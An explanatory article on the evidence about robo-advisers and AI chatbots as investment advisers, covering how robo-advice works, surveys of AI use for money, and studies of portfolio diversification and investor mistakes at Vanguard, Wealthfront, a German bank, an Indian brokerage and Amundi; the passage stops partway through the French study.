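# What the Track Record of Automated Investment Advice Shows About AI Advisers

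## What is automated investment advice, and how does it work?

Automated investment advice is guidance on saving and investing that software, rather than a person, produces for each customer. The best-known form is the robo-adviser, a regulated online service that uses a customer's answers to choose a portfolio (a set of investments) and usually manages it afterwards. American start-ups such as Betterment and Wealthfront brought robo-advisers to ordinary investors in the 2010s. Banks and brokerages followed with their own, and several firms have since closed theirs. Since 2023, many people have also asked AI chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, about money. General-purpose chatbots were not built to manage portfolios, so findings about robo-advisers may not apply to them. Both are worth using only if their advice leaves the customer better off than the alternative, which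 may be a human adviser or no adviser.

### One client and 10,000 dollars

Most robo-advisers follow roughly the steps described in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025). They give the client a questionnaire, build a portfolio, and then monitor it, rebalance it and manage taxes. Suppose a client named Anna is 35 and has 10,000 dollars in an ordinary taxable account, and she does not expect to need the money for twenty years.

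The questionnaire covers Anna's age, income, job security and time horizon, and how she would react if her savings lost a fifth of their value. The software gives each answer points and adds them up to get a score, say 7 out of 10. According to D'Acunto and Rossi's *Robo-Advising* (2020), the common American services sort clients into categories and propose the same plan to everyone in a category. These services typically disregard such things as a client's other assets or a child's coming college bills.

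Each category has a model portfolio. The service uses estimates of how much stocks and bonds will return, how much they fluctuate and how closely they move together to calculate the mix with the highest expected return at each level of risk. This method goes back to the economist Harry Markowitz in the 1950s. Anna's 7 corresponds to 45% American stocks, 25% foreign stocks and 30% bonds, so the service puts $4,500 into an index fund of American stocks, $2,500 into one of foreign stocks and $3,000 into one of bonds. An index fund holds all or nearly all the securities on a published list, such as the 500 large companies of the S&P 500, and doesn't try to pick winners.

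That makes it cheap. A fund's expense ratio is the percentage of the money in it that it charges each year. People in finance measure such small percentages in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If Anna's funds charge 8 basis points on average and the service charges another 25, she pays 33 basis points, or about 33 dollars in the first year.

Suppose that after a year the American stocks have risen 30%, the foreign stocks have fallen 10% and the bonds have not moved. Anna now has $5,850 in American stocks, $2,250 in foreign stocks and $3,000 in bonds, or $11,100 in all. American stocks make up 53% of her portfolio instead of 45%. To keep the risk at the level Anna agreed to, the software rebalances the portfolio, which means restoring the original proportions. It sells $855 of American stocks and puts $525 into foreign stocks and $330 into bonds.

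The sale has a tax cost, because about 197 of those 855 dollars are profit. The software offsets this gain through tax-loss harvesting. The foreign fund is worth 250 dollars less than Anna paid, so before topping it up, the software sells the whole holding and buys a similar fund of foreign stocks. It has to be a different fund because American tax rules disallow the loss if the seller promptly buys back substantially the same thing. The 250-dollar loss cancels the 197-dollar gain and leaves 53 dollars to set against something else. Much of this saving is only postponed tax, because the replacement fund has a lower purchase price, which will make Anna's taxable gain larger when she finally sells it.

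### Measuring risk, and the usual mistakes

Volatility, the standard deviation of a portfolio's yearly returns, is the usual measure of how much the portfolio fluctuates. If Anna's portfolio returns 7% a year on average with a volatility of 10%, her return will lie between −3% and 17% in about two years out of three. The Sharpe ratio compares reward with risk by dividing the return above the safe rate by volatility. With a safe rate of 3%, Anna's is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. A single company's share might have an expected return of 9% and a volatility of 30%, which gives (9 − 3) / 30 = 0.2. The share has a higher expected return than Anna's portfolio but offers half as much reward for each unit of risk.

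Much of the share's volatility is idiosyncratic risk, which comes from events at the particular company, such as a failed product, a fire or a fraud. Diversification, which means spreading money over many assets, removes this risk because such events mostly do not hit different companies at the same time. If each of N equal holdings has independent idiosyncratic volatility of 25%, the portfolio's idiosyncratic volatility is 25% divided by the square root of N, which is 12.5% for four shares and 2.5% for a hundred. Diversifying across companies does not remove the risk of events that hit all of them, such as a recession. Ordinary investors have often diversified little. D'Acunto and Rossi cite studies in which the median client of a large American brokerage held three stocks in the 1990s, and the median investor in a 2013–2015 American sample held four.

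Other mistakes concern timing. The disposition effect is the tendency to sell winning investments too soon and hold losing ones too long. This also wastes tax relief, because gains are taxable and losses can offset them. Trend chasing means buying assets because their prices have recently risen. Many investors also trade too much and favour companies close to home.

### Who decides, and who pays

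Anna bought delegated management. She chose the service, answered its questions and approved the plan, and she can withdraw her money, but the service doesn't need her consent for individual trades. D'Acunto and Rossi prefer to call such services "robo-managers". These services usually charge a yearly percentage of the client's assets, on top of the costs inside the funds. Feng and colleagues see this fee structure as an attempt to avoid the sales commissions that distort human advice. A service can still earn money in less visible ways, as Charles Schwab's did from the cash in its clients' portfolios. Hybrid advisers, such as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, add a human who can answer questions and override some of the software's choices.

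Recommendation-only advice proposes trades but leaves the user to decide each time whether to make them. D'Acunto and Rossi describe a tool at an Indian brokerage that calculates the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio and lists the trades needed to reach it, which the customer can then carry out with a click. Brokerages generally offer such tools to people who already trade with them, and earn their money from commissions or from payments for routing orders, so more trading can increase their income.

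A basic AI chatbot leaves almost everything to the user, including what to ask, which facts to mention, whether to believe the answer, where to buy investments, and whether to review the decision the next year. It has no fixed questionnaire, and rewording a question can change the answer. Users pay a monthly subscription or use it for free.

These boundaries have started to blur. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting American subscribers to its Pro plan connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT, according to the technology site Thurrott. By November Anthropic's Claude had a similar feature, and *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) compares the two. More than 150,000 customers of the brokerage Robinhood have opened accounts in which AI agents can trade, according to *AI financial advice lifts demand for human advisors, says Vanguard* (Almazora, 2026). By default the customer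 must approve each trade, which makes the agent a recommendation-only adviser, but a customer who turns that setting off has moved to delegated management.

The law also treats robo-advisers and general-purpose chatbots differently. In the United States, the companies behind robo-advisers ordinarily register as investment advisers and owe clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests ahead of their own. This duty applies whether a person or software picks the portfolio. The supplier of a general-purpose chatbot ordinarily owes its users no such duty. *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) quotes the financial planner Bobbi Rebell as saying, "There's no AI that is a fiduciary." That is right about ChatGPT but too sweeping as a general rule, because the duty applies to firms and people, and a registered adviser still owes it when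 it gives clients a chatbot to use. *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Reid, president of the adviser network Osaic, said there was "no way" she would give an "unregulated AI tool" her bank details. Reid's firm competes with such tools, but the legal gap she has in mind exists.

### The human adviser as the comparison

Automation looked promising largely because human advice had a poor record, starting with its cost. Feng and colleagues cite Canadian evidence that advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, about 1.5 percentage points more than comparable funds that adjust automatically with the investor's age. At 2.5%, an investor with 10,000 dollars pays 250 dollars a year, compared with Anna's 33. Advisers also have limited time, so they tend to prefer wealthy clients.

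To test the quality of financial advice, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained actors to advisers and had them present different portfolios and misconceptions. Some wanted to chase past returns, some held a lot of their employer's stock, and others already owned the diversified set of cheap index funds that a textbook would recommend. The advisers failed to correct the mistakes, often reinforced those that were profitable to them, and pushed expensive actively managed funds (in which a manager picks the investments) even on clients who had started with the textbook portfolio. Schoar (2015), in *Middle Class Economics Forum*, reported that across the more than 250 visits, all in the Boston area, advisers encouraged index funds in 7.5% of the sessions and strongly pushed active funds in half. Advisers with a fiduciary duty did better than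 brokers, but the comparison is only suggestive, because more scrupulous people may choose the stricter career.

Greed alone does not seem to explain these results, because advisers invested their own money in much the same way. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses Canadian data that include the advisers' own investments. Advisers traded often, chased returns, under-diversified and bought expensive active funds for themselves, just as they did for clients, and they continued to do so after leaving the industry. An earlier draft (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) covers 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013. The average expense ratio was 2.43% in the advisers' portfolios and 2.36% in the clients'. Both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than investors would normally earn for taking the same risks.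 If the advisers had held costly funds merely to impress clients, their own results should have been no worse than their clients', but the average adviser would have done better by copying the clients.

The draft also shows how much advisers' opinions influenced their clients' investing. Client characteristics such as age, income and risk tolerance explained 1.0% of the variation in how much clients chased returns. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 16.5%. The influence persisted among clients who had to change advisers because their old one had died, retired or resigned, so clients choosing like-minded advisers cannot fully explain it.

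The Boston study does not distinguish cynical advisers from sincere ones, since both would push active funds. The Canadian study separates the two and finds that advisers mostly believed in what they recommended. Commissions may still be partly to blame, because an industry that pays people to sell expensive funds may well attract and keep those who believe in them. But removing the conflict of interest would not by itself produce good advice, because advisers' mistaken beliefs would also have to be corrected.

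Software seemed able to do both. D'Acunto and Rossi list its hoped-for benefits as low fees, service for people with any amount of money, and rules that a regulator can inspect and a company can improve. But because the same rules apply to every client, an error in them reaches every client. People also want more than returns from an adviser. In survey evidence that D'Acunto and Rossi cite, clients hired advisers largely for peace of mind, access to an expert's opinion and the chance to hand decisions over, and most did not know how much they were paying.

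### How many people ask AI about money

Most investors still do not use robo-advisers. In June 2026, YouGov polled 854 self-directed American investors, meaning people who hold investments and do not currently use a financial adviser. Of these, 9% said that a robo-adviser handled some of their money, and 14% said that they used AI tools to learn about investment products or strategies. TD Bank's *Nearly 80% of Americans Use AI Tools* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans use AI to help with financial decisions. The 14% and 55% figures are compatible because the two polls covered different groups and used different questions.

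Part of the gap arises because the figures cover different groups of people. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup survey in which 18% of American adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had turned to AI. A quarter of adults had sought none, so the share of all adults is 13 or 14%. The headline on Morga's article rounds the 18% up to "20% of Americans" without saying that the figure covers only people who sought guidance. Other figures cover investors. Almazora reports that about one in three Vanguard customers had used AI for help with personal finance, investing or retirement planning, while International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* reports that 23% of British investors use it to support investment decisions.

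The rest comes from how the surveys define use. El Issa and Renter, in *Data*, report a June 2026 Harris poll for the consumer finance site NerdWallet in which 26% of American adults had asked a chatbot a personal finance question. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) found that 25% had tried at least one use from a list. TD's question about aiding financial decisions is looser, and some respondents may have been thinking of the spending tracker in their banking app. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) comes from the same month as TD's survey and covers chatbot use for any purpose. TD's 55% is therefore unlikely to be the share of adults who use a chatbot for money, unless its online panel uses digital technology much more than the country as a whole.

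TD's comparison with 2025, when it says 10% used AI for their finances, deserves even less weight. A different pollster ran the earlier survey, and TD Bank (2025) announced that 61% of millennials were already managing their finances with AI. Millennials make up more than a quarter of the 2026 sample. If their share was similar in 2025, they alone would have brought the total to about 17%, so the 10% and 61% figures cannot be answers to the same question.

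The best-supported estimate is that a quarter of American adults have ever asked a chatbot about money. OpenAI, quoted by Thurrott, says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments or plans. But *Investors still want advisors, even as AI expands investment choices* (Randall, 2026) reports that among Gen Z investors with at least $100,000, the share who trust AI as a primary source of investment advice fell from 20% to 10% between 2025 and 2026.

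Far fewer people act on what they read. In the Harris poll, 27% of those who had asked a chatbot about money had followed its advice, or 7% of all adults, including those who followed advice on debts and budgets. Verasight asked about investing separately and found that 5% of adults had made a specific investment based on what they learned from AI.

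## Did robo-advisers give people better diversified portfolios?

Studies in the United States and Germany found that people who moved their savings to a robo-adviser generally ended up with better diversified portfolios. How much better off they were is harder to say, because it depends on fees, the money they held elsewhere and what they would have done without the service.

The largest study concerns Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, a hybrid adviser that managed $115 billion in early 2019, more than all other American robo-advisers combined. Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, followed 55,202 clients who had previously managed their own investments at Vanguard, joined the service between January 2015 and December 2017, and stayed for at least six months. On average, these clients were 64 years old and had been Vanguard customers for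 15 years. The median client had $407,652 there. Each new client talked to a human adviser, who explained the proposed plan. Once the client accepted it, the software made the trades and checked every quarter whether the portfolio needed rebalancing.

### What changed in the portfolios

The table gives the averages that Rossi and Utkus report.

| | One month before joining | Six months after joining |
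|---|---|---|
| Index funds, as a share of mutual fund money | 46% | 81% |
| Foreign funds, as a share of mutual fund money | 11% | 31% |
| Stocks, held directly or through funds | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds, held directly or through funds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Number of holdings | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| Yearly fund expenses | 23 basis points | 10 basis points |

The rise in foreign funds is the clearest gain in diversification, because someone who owns only American stocks is fully exposed to an American slump. The rise in index funds is weaker evidence of better diversification, because an actively managed fund that holds 200 companies is also diversified. The main advantage of switching to an index fund is its lower cost.

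The fall in cash was smaller than it looks. Clients tended to build up cash in the last months before they joined, often because they were combining their accounts, so part of the 19% was money to be invested in the new portfolio. Rossi and Utkus allow for this when they measure risk by using what clients held six months before joining.

### Fewer holdings can mean more diversification

The average client had about two fewer holdings after joining. A portfolio with fewer holdings can be better diversified, because a holding can be one company or a fund that owns thousands. Shares in twenty technology companies, for example, carry far more idiosyncratic risk than Anna's three index funds.

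At Vanguard, the median number of holdings stayed at seven, but the highest and lowest counts moved closer to it. The tenth of clients with the most holdings had at least 23 before joining and at least 15 six months after. The tenth with the fewest had at most two before and at most four after. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020), an earlier draft with a somewhat different sample, shows a small increase in the average, from 7.8 to 8.0. It also points out that clients who keep nearly all their money in funds are likely to be very diversified even with five holdings.

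A fall in the number of individual stocks an investor holds matters more, because each stock is a single company. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) found that undiversified investors at the Indian brokerage described earlier became more diversified, while those who were already well diversified ended up with fewer stocks.

A useful measure therefore has to account for the diversification within funds. Loos, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this in *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior*, with data from a large German bank that introduced a robo-adviser in 2014. They used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of each holding's share of the portfolio, so a lower score means better diversification. A portfolio with a single stock scores 1, and one with four equal stocks scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The researchers treated every fund as fifty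 equal positions, so a portfolio with a single fund scores 50 × 0.02² = 0.02, lower than the 0.05 for twenty equal stocks.

Before joining the robo-adviser, the bank's existing customers had an average concentration score of 0.203, about the same as a portfolio split equally among five stocks. Joining was associated with a fall of 0.117, to roughly the score of a portfolio split equally among twelve. The German share of their stock investments fell by 10 percentage points from 35%, and the share of index funds rose by 21 points from 12%.

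Counting each fund as fifty positions is only a convention, though. It makes a fund of mining companies look as diversified as a global fund, and it counts two funds that track the same index as a hundred separate positions. The direction of the German result is believable, but its exact size depends on this assumption. Rossi and Utkus avoid the problem by estimating risk from each fund's past price movements.

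### How the Sharpe ratio rose while expected returns fell

A few years of returns are a poor guide to what a portfolio will earn in the long run, so Rossi and Utkus predicted returns instead. They estimated how strongly each stock or fund had moved with the world stock market, using data from as far back as 1990. They then assumed that its return above the safe rate would be proportional to the market's, which averaged 5.3% a year. If a fund typically moves by 0.6% when the world market moves by 1%, its expected return is 0.6 × 5.3% ≈ 3.2% a year above the safe rate. Movements unrelated to the market count as idiosyncratic risk and add nothing to the expected return.

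They applied this to about 38,000 clients for whom they could match at least 90% of the portfolio with return data. The average expected return above the safe rate fell by about 6%, from 3.22% to 3.03%. Volatility fell by 15.8%, from 9.29% to 7.82%, and idiosyncratic volatility fell by 27.6%, from 2.93% to 2.12%. Clients therefore got more expected return for each unit of risk, and the average Sharpe ratio rose by 16.1%, from 0.329 to 0.382. For an average client with $100,000, expected return fell by $190 a year, and the typical yearly swing in the portfolio shrank from $9,290 to $7,820.

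The 16.1% figure comes from comparing two group averages. When Rossi and Utkus compared each client before and after joining, the average improvement was 10.9%, or 7.4% with the American stock market as the benchmark. These are better estimates of what joining did for a typical client.

Idiosyncratic risk fell by the largest percentage, but there was little of it to remove, because these clients already held mostly funds and had only 4% of their money in individual stocks. Components of risk can be added together when they are measured as variances, which are squared volatilities. The averages and spreads that Rossi and Utkus report imply that idiosyncratic risk accounts for only about a fifth of the fall in total variance. Much of the rest probably came from clients who had owned almost nothing but stocks. According to the 2020 draft, the service cut the stock share of such clients from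 about 95% to about 70%. Adding bonds diversifies a portfolio, but it is also just a way of taking less risk, which clients could have done without an adviser.

The method also assumes that clients have no skill at picking investments. A client who chose good companies through sound judgement gets no credit for it and is still penalised for the extra risk. That assumption is reasonable for most people who manage their own savings, but it means that the higher Sharpe ratio is a model's prediction and not a measure of what clients earned.

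### What the service cost

Clients' average total fees rose from 23 to 40 basis points when they switched from managing their own money to Vanguard's robo-adviser. For a client with $400,000, that is an increase from $920 to $1,600 a year. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* lists lower fees among its main findings. This is true of fund expenses, which fell from 23 to 10 basis points, but Vanguard also charged an advisory fee of 30 basis points on assets below $5 million.

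Before joining, three quarters of clients had paid 25 basis points or less in fund expenses, so the advisory fee alone was more than all they had paid before. The new total was still far below the 2.5% a year that advised portfolios cost in Canada. But for someone who had been managing without an adviser, the relevant comparison is with the 23 basis points.

The improvement in the Sharpe ratio may be much smaller after fees. Rossi and Utkus do not mention deducting the advisory fee from the 2024 performance figures, and a return predicted from market movements would not include it. In a rough calculation, dividing the average expected return by the average volatility gives 0.347 before investors joined and 0.387 after, an improvement of 12%. Subtracting 23 basis points from the first return and 40 from the second lowers the ratios to 0.322 and 0.336, an improvement of 4% to 5%. If the predicted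 returns already allow for fund expenses, only the 30-basis-point advisory fee needs to be subtracted, and the improvement is less than 1%.

These figures use averages and depend on the expected return on stocks. The American market's average reward over the same period was 7.9%, and a fee of 30 basis points takes a smaller share of that. But using the study's main benchmark, fees would take more than half of the gain.

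The 2020 draft did subtract a fee of 30 basis points a year, and it used the returns that clients actually received. Measured over six months, clients' Sharpe ratios still went from 0.014 below the American market's before they joined to 0.115 above it afterwards. This is some evidence that the gain does not come only from ignoring the fee. However, the data cover 2015 to 2017, when the American market had a Sharpe ratio of 0.88, and results over a few months of such a strong market depend heavily on luck.

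The average Vanguard client's risk-adjusted return probably rose a little after costs, but by much less than 16%. The fee also paid for financial planning and access to human advisers, and the service saved clients some time. The Sharpe ratio doesn't measure these benefits.

### Would the clients have improved anyway?

Rossi and Utkus say that readers should treat their results as "descriptive rather than causal", because clients chose whether and when to join. This could introduce selection bias, the error that arises when people who choose a service differ from those who do not. For example, people may join when they have already decided to put their finances in order.

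They reply that the portfolio changes are "mechanical". The software chose the new portfolio with a method that clients did not know in advance. According to the 2020 draft, if clients' own intentions had caused the changes, clients would have needed to know enough to redesign their portfolios when they joined, but not before. Clients with similar characteristics would also have had to arrive at the same portfolio independently, whatever they had owned before.

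This is convincing evidence that the service changed what clients held. The software bought the foreign funds and the bonds, and it is very unlikely that tens of thousands of people would have done the same at the same moment on their own. The evidence is less convincing about how much clients benefited, because that depends on what they would otherwise have held, and their old portfolios are only a guess at that. Many clients were near retirement, and some might soon have sold stocks and bought bonds themselves, or put everything into a fund that adjusts automatically with age. If so, part of the improvement would have happened without the service, and at a lower cost.

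The 2020 draft tries to address this by using differences in when clients joined. Suppose one client joined in January 2016 and another in July 2014, and their Sharpe ratios moved almost identically once both were in the service. The draft compares their results in 2015, when only the second client had advice. Clients without advice did worse. But the service gave many people similar portfolios, so two clients whose results match inside it could have invested very differently outside it. The comparison therefore accounts for when people chose to join better than for how they would have invested alone.

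The German bank offers a more direct check because it advertised its robo-adviser to randomly chosen customers at different times. Loos and colleagues found that portfolios changed more among customers who joined after the bank contacted them than among those who joined unprompted. The reverse would be expected if people joined because they had already decided to invest differently. Among the customers the bank contacted, those who joined within 30 days changed their portfolios about as much as those who took longer, and their diversification improved more. These findings make it less likely that an earlier decision to invest differently explains the results, but they don't rule it out, because customers still chose whether to respond. Loos and colleagues call the evidence limited.

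Rossi and Utkus also could see only the money that clients kept at Vanguard. A client with a perfectly diversified Vanguard account might have the same amount in an employer's shares elsewhere. To check, they used household wealth estimates from the credit bureau Equifax to pick out about 8,000 clients who seemed to keep nearly all their financial wealth at Vanguard. This group's average Sharpe ratio rose from 0.334 to 0.385, almost the same as in the full sample.

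That helps only a little, because the estimates describe small postal areas, not individual households. For a tenth of clients, the money at Vanguard came to at least 2.4 times their estimated total wealth. The estimates also leave out 401(k) plans, the workplace retirement accounts in which many Americans keep much of their savings. Loos and colleagues could see customers' other investment accounts at the same bank. Diversification also improved slightly in those accounts, although the preference for German investments grew stronger. Customers were therefore not cancelling out the robo-adviser's diversification with their other money at the bank.

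Utkus worked at Vanguard as a researcher until August 2020, and Rossi was an unpaid consultant to the company, a role that gave him access to the data. Both declare no conflicts of interest. Their ties to Vanguard matter little for the holdings, which are facts about accounts, but give more reason for caution about the welfare gain, which depends on judgements about the benchmark and the fee.

### The same person's real and automated portfolios

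In *Automated Financial Management*, Reher and Sun (2019) compared people's existing portfolios with the ones a robo-adviser offered them. They therefore did not have to guess what clients would have held without the service, as researchers do in before-and-after studies. In January 2016, the robo-adviser Wealthfront launched a free online tool for people considering its service. Users let the tool read their account at another brokerage and answered Wealthfront's usual questionnaire, and the tool showed them the portfolio they would get as clients. By November 2016, this had produced 2,654 pairs of existing and proposed portfolios, including pairs for people who turned the offer down.

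| Average | Existing brokerage portfolio | Automated portfolio on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return above the safe rate | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Volatility | 19.6% | 14.1% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.259 | 0.363 |
| Idiosyncratic share of variance | 44% | 16% |
| Total fees, including advisory fees | 49 basis points | 37 basis points |

The Sharpe ratio of the automated portfolios was 40% higher. Reher and Sun also used models to predict returns, but they averaged the results of five models, so the finding does not depend on a single assumption about how markets reward risk.

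This comparison avoids two of the possible problems with the Vanguard study. It covers everyone who used the tool, so the decision to join cannot bias it. It also compares two portfolios for the same person at the same time, so changes in the market or in the person's plans cannot explain the difference.

Costs are also less of a concern here. Reher and Sun counted both advisory fees and fund expenses, and the automated portfolios were cheaper by 12 basis points. Even after subtracting the full 37 basis points from the automated portfolio's return and nothing from the brokerage portfolio's, the automated portfolio's Sharpe ratio is still about 0.34, compared with 0.26 for the brokerage portfolio.

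Diversification improved more than at Vanguard mainly because these portfolios were less diversified to begin with. Idiosyncratic risk made up 44% of the variance in these brokerage accounts, compared with roughly 13% among the Vanguard clients, who held mostly funds. Reher and Sun found that the improvement was about twice as large for accounts with more than half their value in individual stocks. How much a robo-adviser improves diversification therefore depends heavily on what its clients owned before.

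The comparison has its own weaknesses. Everyone in it had chosen to try the tool, and the sample was young and rich, with a median age of 34 and a median brokerage account of more than $400,000. The tool read only one account per person, which might have been the one they used for riskier investments while they kept safer savings in a workplace plan. Reher and Sun also left out directly held bonds and options, which are hard to price, but few portfolios contained them. Sun worked at Wealthfront, which supplied the data. Most importantly, they compared the portfolio each person held with one that Wealthfront proposed, and a client who accepted the proposal could still have abandoned it in the next crash.

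### An experiment with random assignment

Unlike these studies, *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) randomly assigned who received robo-advice, in an online experiment in Britain in 2022. Each of the 742 participants received £50 of experimental money to invest over ten weeks, and 100 of them, chosen at random, were paid what their portfolio was worth at the end. One group invested without advice. Another received a weekly recommendation based on their attitude to risk, which the researchers had measured by having them choose among lotteries. For a third group, the software carried out the recommendation unless the investor overruled it.

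From the fourth week, the experiment included a clear test of diversification. Each week had three equally likely outcomes. One asset turned £1 into £2.80 in the first outcome and into 10p in the other two. Another turned £1 into £2.80 in the second outcome and into 10p in the other two. Each returned £1 on average. Splitting £1 evenly between them returned £1.45 in two outcomes and 10p in the third, which also averages £1 but has half the standard deviation. Anyone who dislikes risk should therefore hold the two in equal amounts.

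People who invested alone got this right 22% of the time, allowing for small deviations. The figure was 48% with recommendations and 95% when the software carried them out. Lambrecht and colleagues did not preregister this analysis, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

They also measured the total cost of the investors' mistakes, including those unrelated to diversification. They used the certainty equivalent, the safe amount that an investor would value as much as a given risky portfolio. Compared with the best possible choices, people investing alone lost the equivalent of £10.00 out of their £50. Those with recommendations lost £5.37, and those with automatic implementation lost £2.55.

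People were assigned at random, so the advice caused these differences. But the market was artificial and had no fees, and the researchers designed the software to recommend the best portfolio for each person. The experiment is therefore evidence about what people do with good automated advice, not about whether commercial robo-advisers supply it. Even when the software showed them the right split, people who had to make the trades themselves held it only about half the time.

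## Did automated advice reduce investors' behavioural mistakes?

Investors who took automated advice made some common mistakes less often, but there is much less evidence that they learned to avoid those mistakes on their own.

Suppose Anna used to sell her winning investments too soon, and stops after she joins a robo-adviser. She may have understood the mistake, in which case she should also do better with money she manages herself. Or the software may just be making the trades for her, and she would sell winners too soon again if she left. Her mistakes may also have shifted to decisions she still makes, such as when to deposit money or quit. If she stays invested while her $10,000 falls by 20% and then rises by 25%, she ends with $10,000. If she leaves at the bottom and returns after the recovery, she has lost $2,000, even though the software made no bad trades.

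### A tool for people who pick stocks

The most detailed evidence on individual mistakes comes from the Indian brokerage that D’Acunto and colleagues studied. In July 2015 the brokerage, which had more than 800,000 retail accounts, introduced the free, recommendation-only portfolio optimiser described earlier. The optimiser uses three years of daily prices to choose among the stocks a client already owns and up to 15 others that the brokerage selects. It shows clients their current portfolio next to the proposed one. The median user tried it once.

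The people who tried it were already active investors. According to a 2018 draft of the study, users and non-users were similar in age, sex and trading experience, but users logged in 658 times over the period, compared with 433 for non-users, and made 186 trades, compared with 122. The tool may have caused some of this gap, because the counts include the months after people adopted it. To avoid comparing different kinds of people, the researchers mainly compared each user's behaviour before and after they first used the tool.

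The researchers looked at three mistakes. The first was the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning stocks more readily than losing ones. They measured it by comparing the share of winners that investors sold with the share of losers. Someone who owns ten winners and ten losers, and sells two winners and one loser, has sold 20% of the winners and 10% of the losers, a gap of 10 percentage points. The second was trend chasing, measured by the number of days the stock had risen in the five trading days before a purchase. The third was the rank effect, the tendency to sell the best and worst performers in a portfolio and ignore those in the middle.

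| Mistake | Measure | Before first use | Fall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition effect | Share of winners sold minus share of losers sold | About 2 percentage points | About 0.6 points (30%) |
| Trend chasing | Days on which the stock rose, out of the five before purchase | 2.45 days | 0.03 days (1.2%) |
| Rank effect | Share of best performers sold minus share of middling ones sold | 22% of best performers sold | 5.7 points (26%) |

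The disposition effect and the rank effect both fell substantially, but neither disappeared. These two declines are not independent findings, because an investor's best performers are usually also winners. Sales of the worst performers, the other half of the rank effect, did not change, but the tendency to sell them had been weak from the start.

The tool's measured effect on trend chasing was close to zero. Before people used the tool, the stocks they bought had risen on slightly fewer than half of the preceding days, so the average user was not chasing short-term trends. The tool may even encourage users to chase longer-term trends because, as D'Acunto and colleagues point out, it probably gives too much weight to stocks that have risen strongly over the past few years.

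The disposition measure also has a weakness, because it depends on how many stocks a person owns. An investor who sells one winner has a gap of 50 percentage points if they held two winners and two losers, but 25 points if they held four of each. People with one or two stocks roughly doubled that number after using the tool, so their measured bias could fall even if they chose what to sell in the same way as before. The change in the number of stocks cannot explain an improvement among people with more than ten, who held fewer afterwards. But the draft reports that improvements were less common among people with more than five.

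Among clients who had shown the disposition effect, the bias fell for about 60% of the least affected quarter and almost 85% of the most affected quarter. This could mean that the tool helped the most affected clients most, but a similar pattern could appear even if the tool did nothing, because someone who happens to sell unusually many winners in one period will probably sell fewer in the next.

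### Better portfolios for some, more trading for others

The tool's other effects depended on how many stocks clients already owned. Clients with one or two stocks had the largest fall in volatility, and their returns improved relative to the market. Clients with more than ten stocks paid more in trading fees without improving their average performance. Across all users, fees rose by 155 rupees a month, or about 15%, but the increase was statistically clear only among clients who were already diversified.

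In a later presentation, D'Acunto and colleagues said that these clients "use the optimizer too often". The portfolio that the tool calculates as best changes with prices, so it can recommend new trades each time clients use it. For diversified clients, the tool may therefore have replaced the mistake of selling the wrong stocks with that of trading too much.

In *Discussion on "The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising"* (An, 2018), the finance researcher Li An argued that clients' gains should be measured by the Sharpe ratio after fees. By that measure, the clients with few stocks probably gained, since their risk fell, their returns rose and their fees did not clearly change. The diversified clients may have lost. An also noted that someone who follows Markowitz's theory faithfully would hardly trade, whereas a brokerage wants its clients to trade often.

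### Would the users have changed anyway?

As at Vanguard, selection bias is a concern, because people may have tried the tool after deciding to invest more carefully. To address this, D'Acunto and colleagues studied days when the brokerage asked its human advisers to call clients and promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who did not pick up when advisers called on the same day.

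All three mistakes fell more among clients who used the tool than among those who missed the call. As before, the number of stocks rose for clients who had owned few and fell for those who had owned many. But volatility fell no more among users than among those who missed the call, so the lower risk in the before-and-after comparison may have had another cause.

An called the method clever but objected that people do not miss calls at random. Some do not answer because they do not want to hear their broker's advice. The comparison also leaves out people who answered but declined to use the tool, so it compares willing clients with a mixture of willing and unwilling ones. D'Acunto and colleagues point out that advisers often called with suggestions of their own, so a conversation alone was unlikely to change anyone's habits. This reasonably addresses the concern that the adviser, rather than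 the tool, changed the client's behaviour, but it does not address An's objection about who answers the phone.

An also found it hard to see why a single recommendation about diversification would affect which stocks people sell. The leading explanations of the disposition effect concern preferences, such as the pleasure of taking a gain, which an optimiser does not change. An suspected the excitement of a new tool might be responsible and asked whether the effects would last. D'Acunto and colleagues say their data cover too short a period to show whether the effect grows as clients learn.

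A simpler explanation is that the tool chose some of the later trades. Investors' reluctance to sell at a loss doesn't affect its recommendations, so a client who accepts its whole list with one click will show less bias that day. D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could come from this mechanical effect or from learning. The Indian results are good evidence that mistakes became less common among users, but they do not show that users became better at choosing trades.

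### French savers who kept control

*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) uses data that separate trades that software prompted from trades people made on their own. The data come from workplace savings plans run by the French asset manager Amundi, where Brière works. In August 2017, Amundi introduced a service that asks savers about their finances and proposes a mix of the funds in their employer's plan. If a saver accepts, the software sets up the portfolio. When the mix later drifts too far from the target, the software emails the saver, who decides whether to rebalance.

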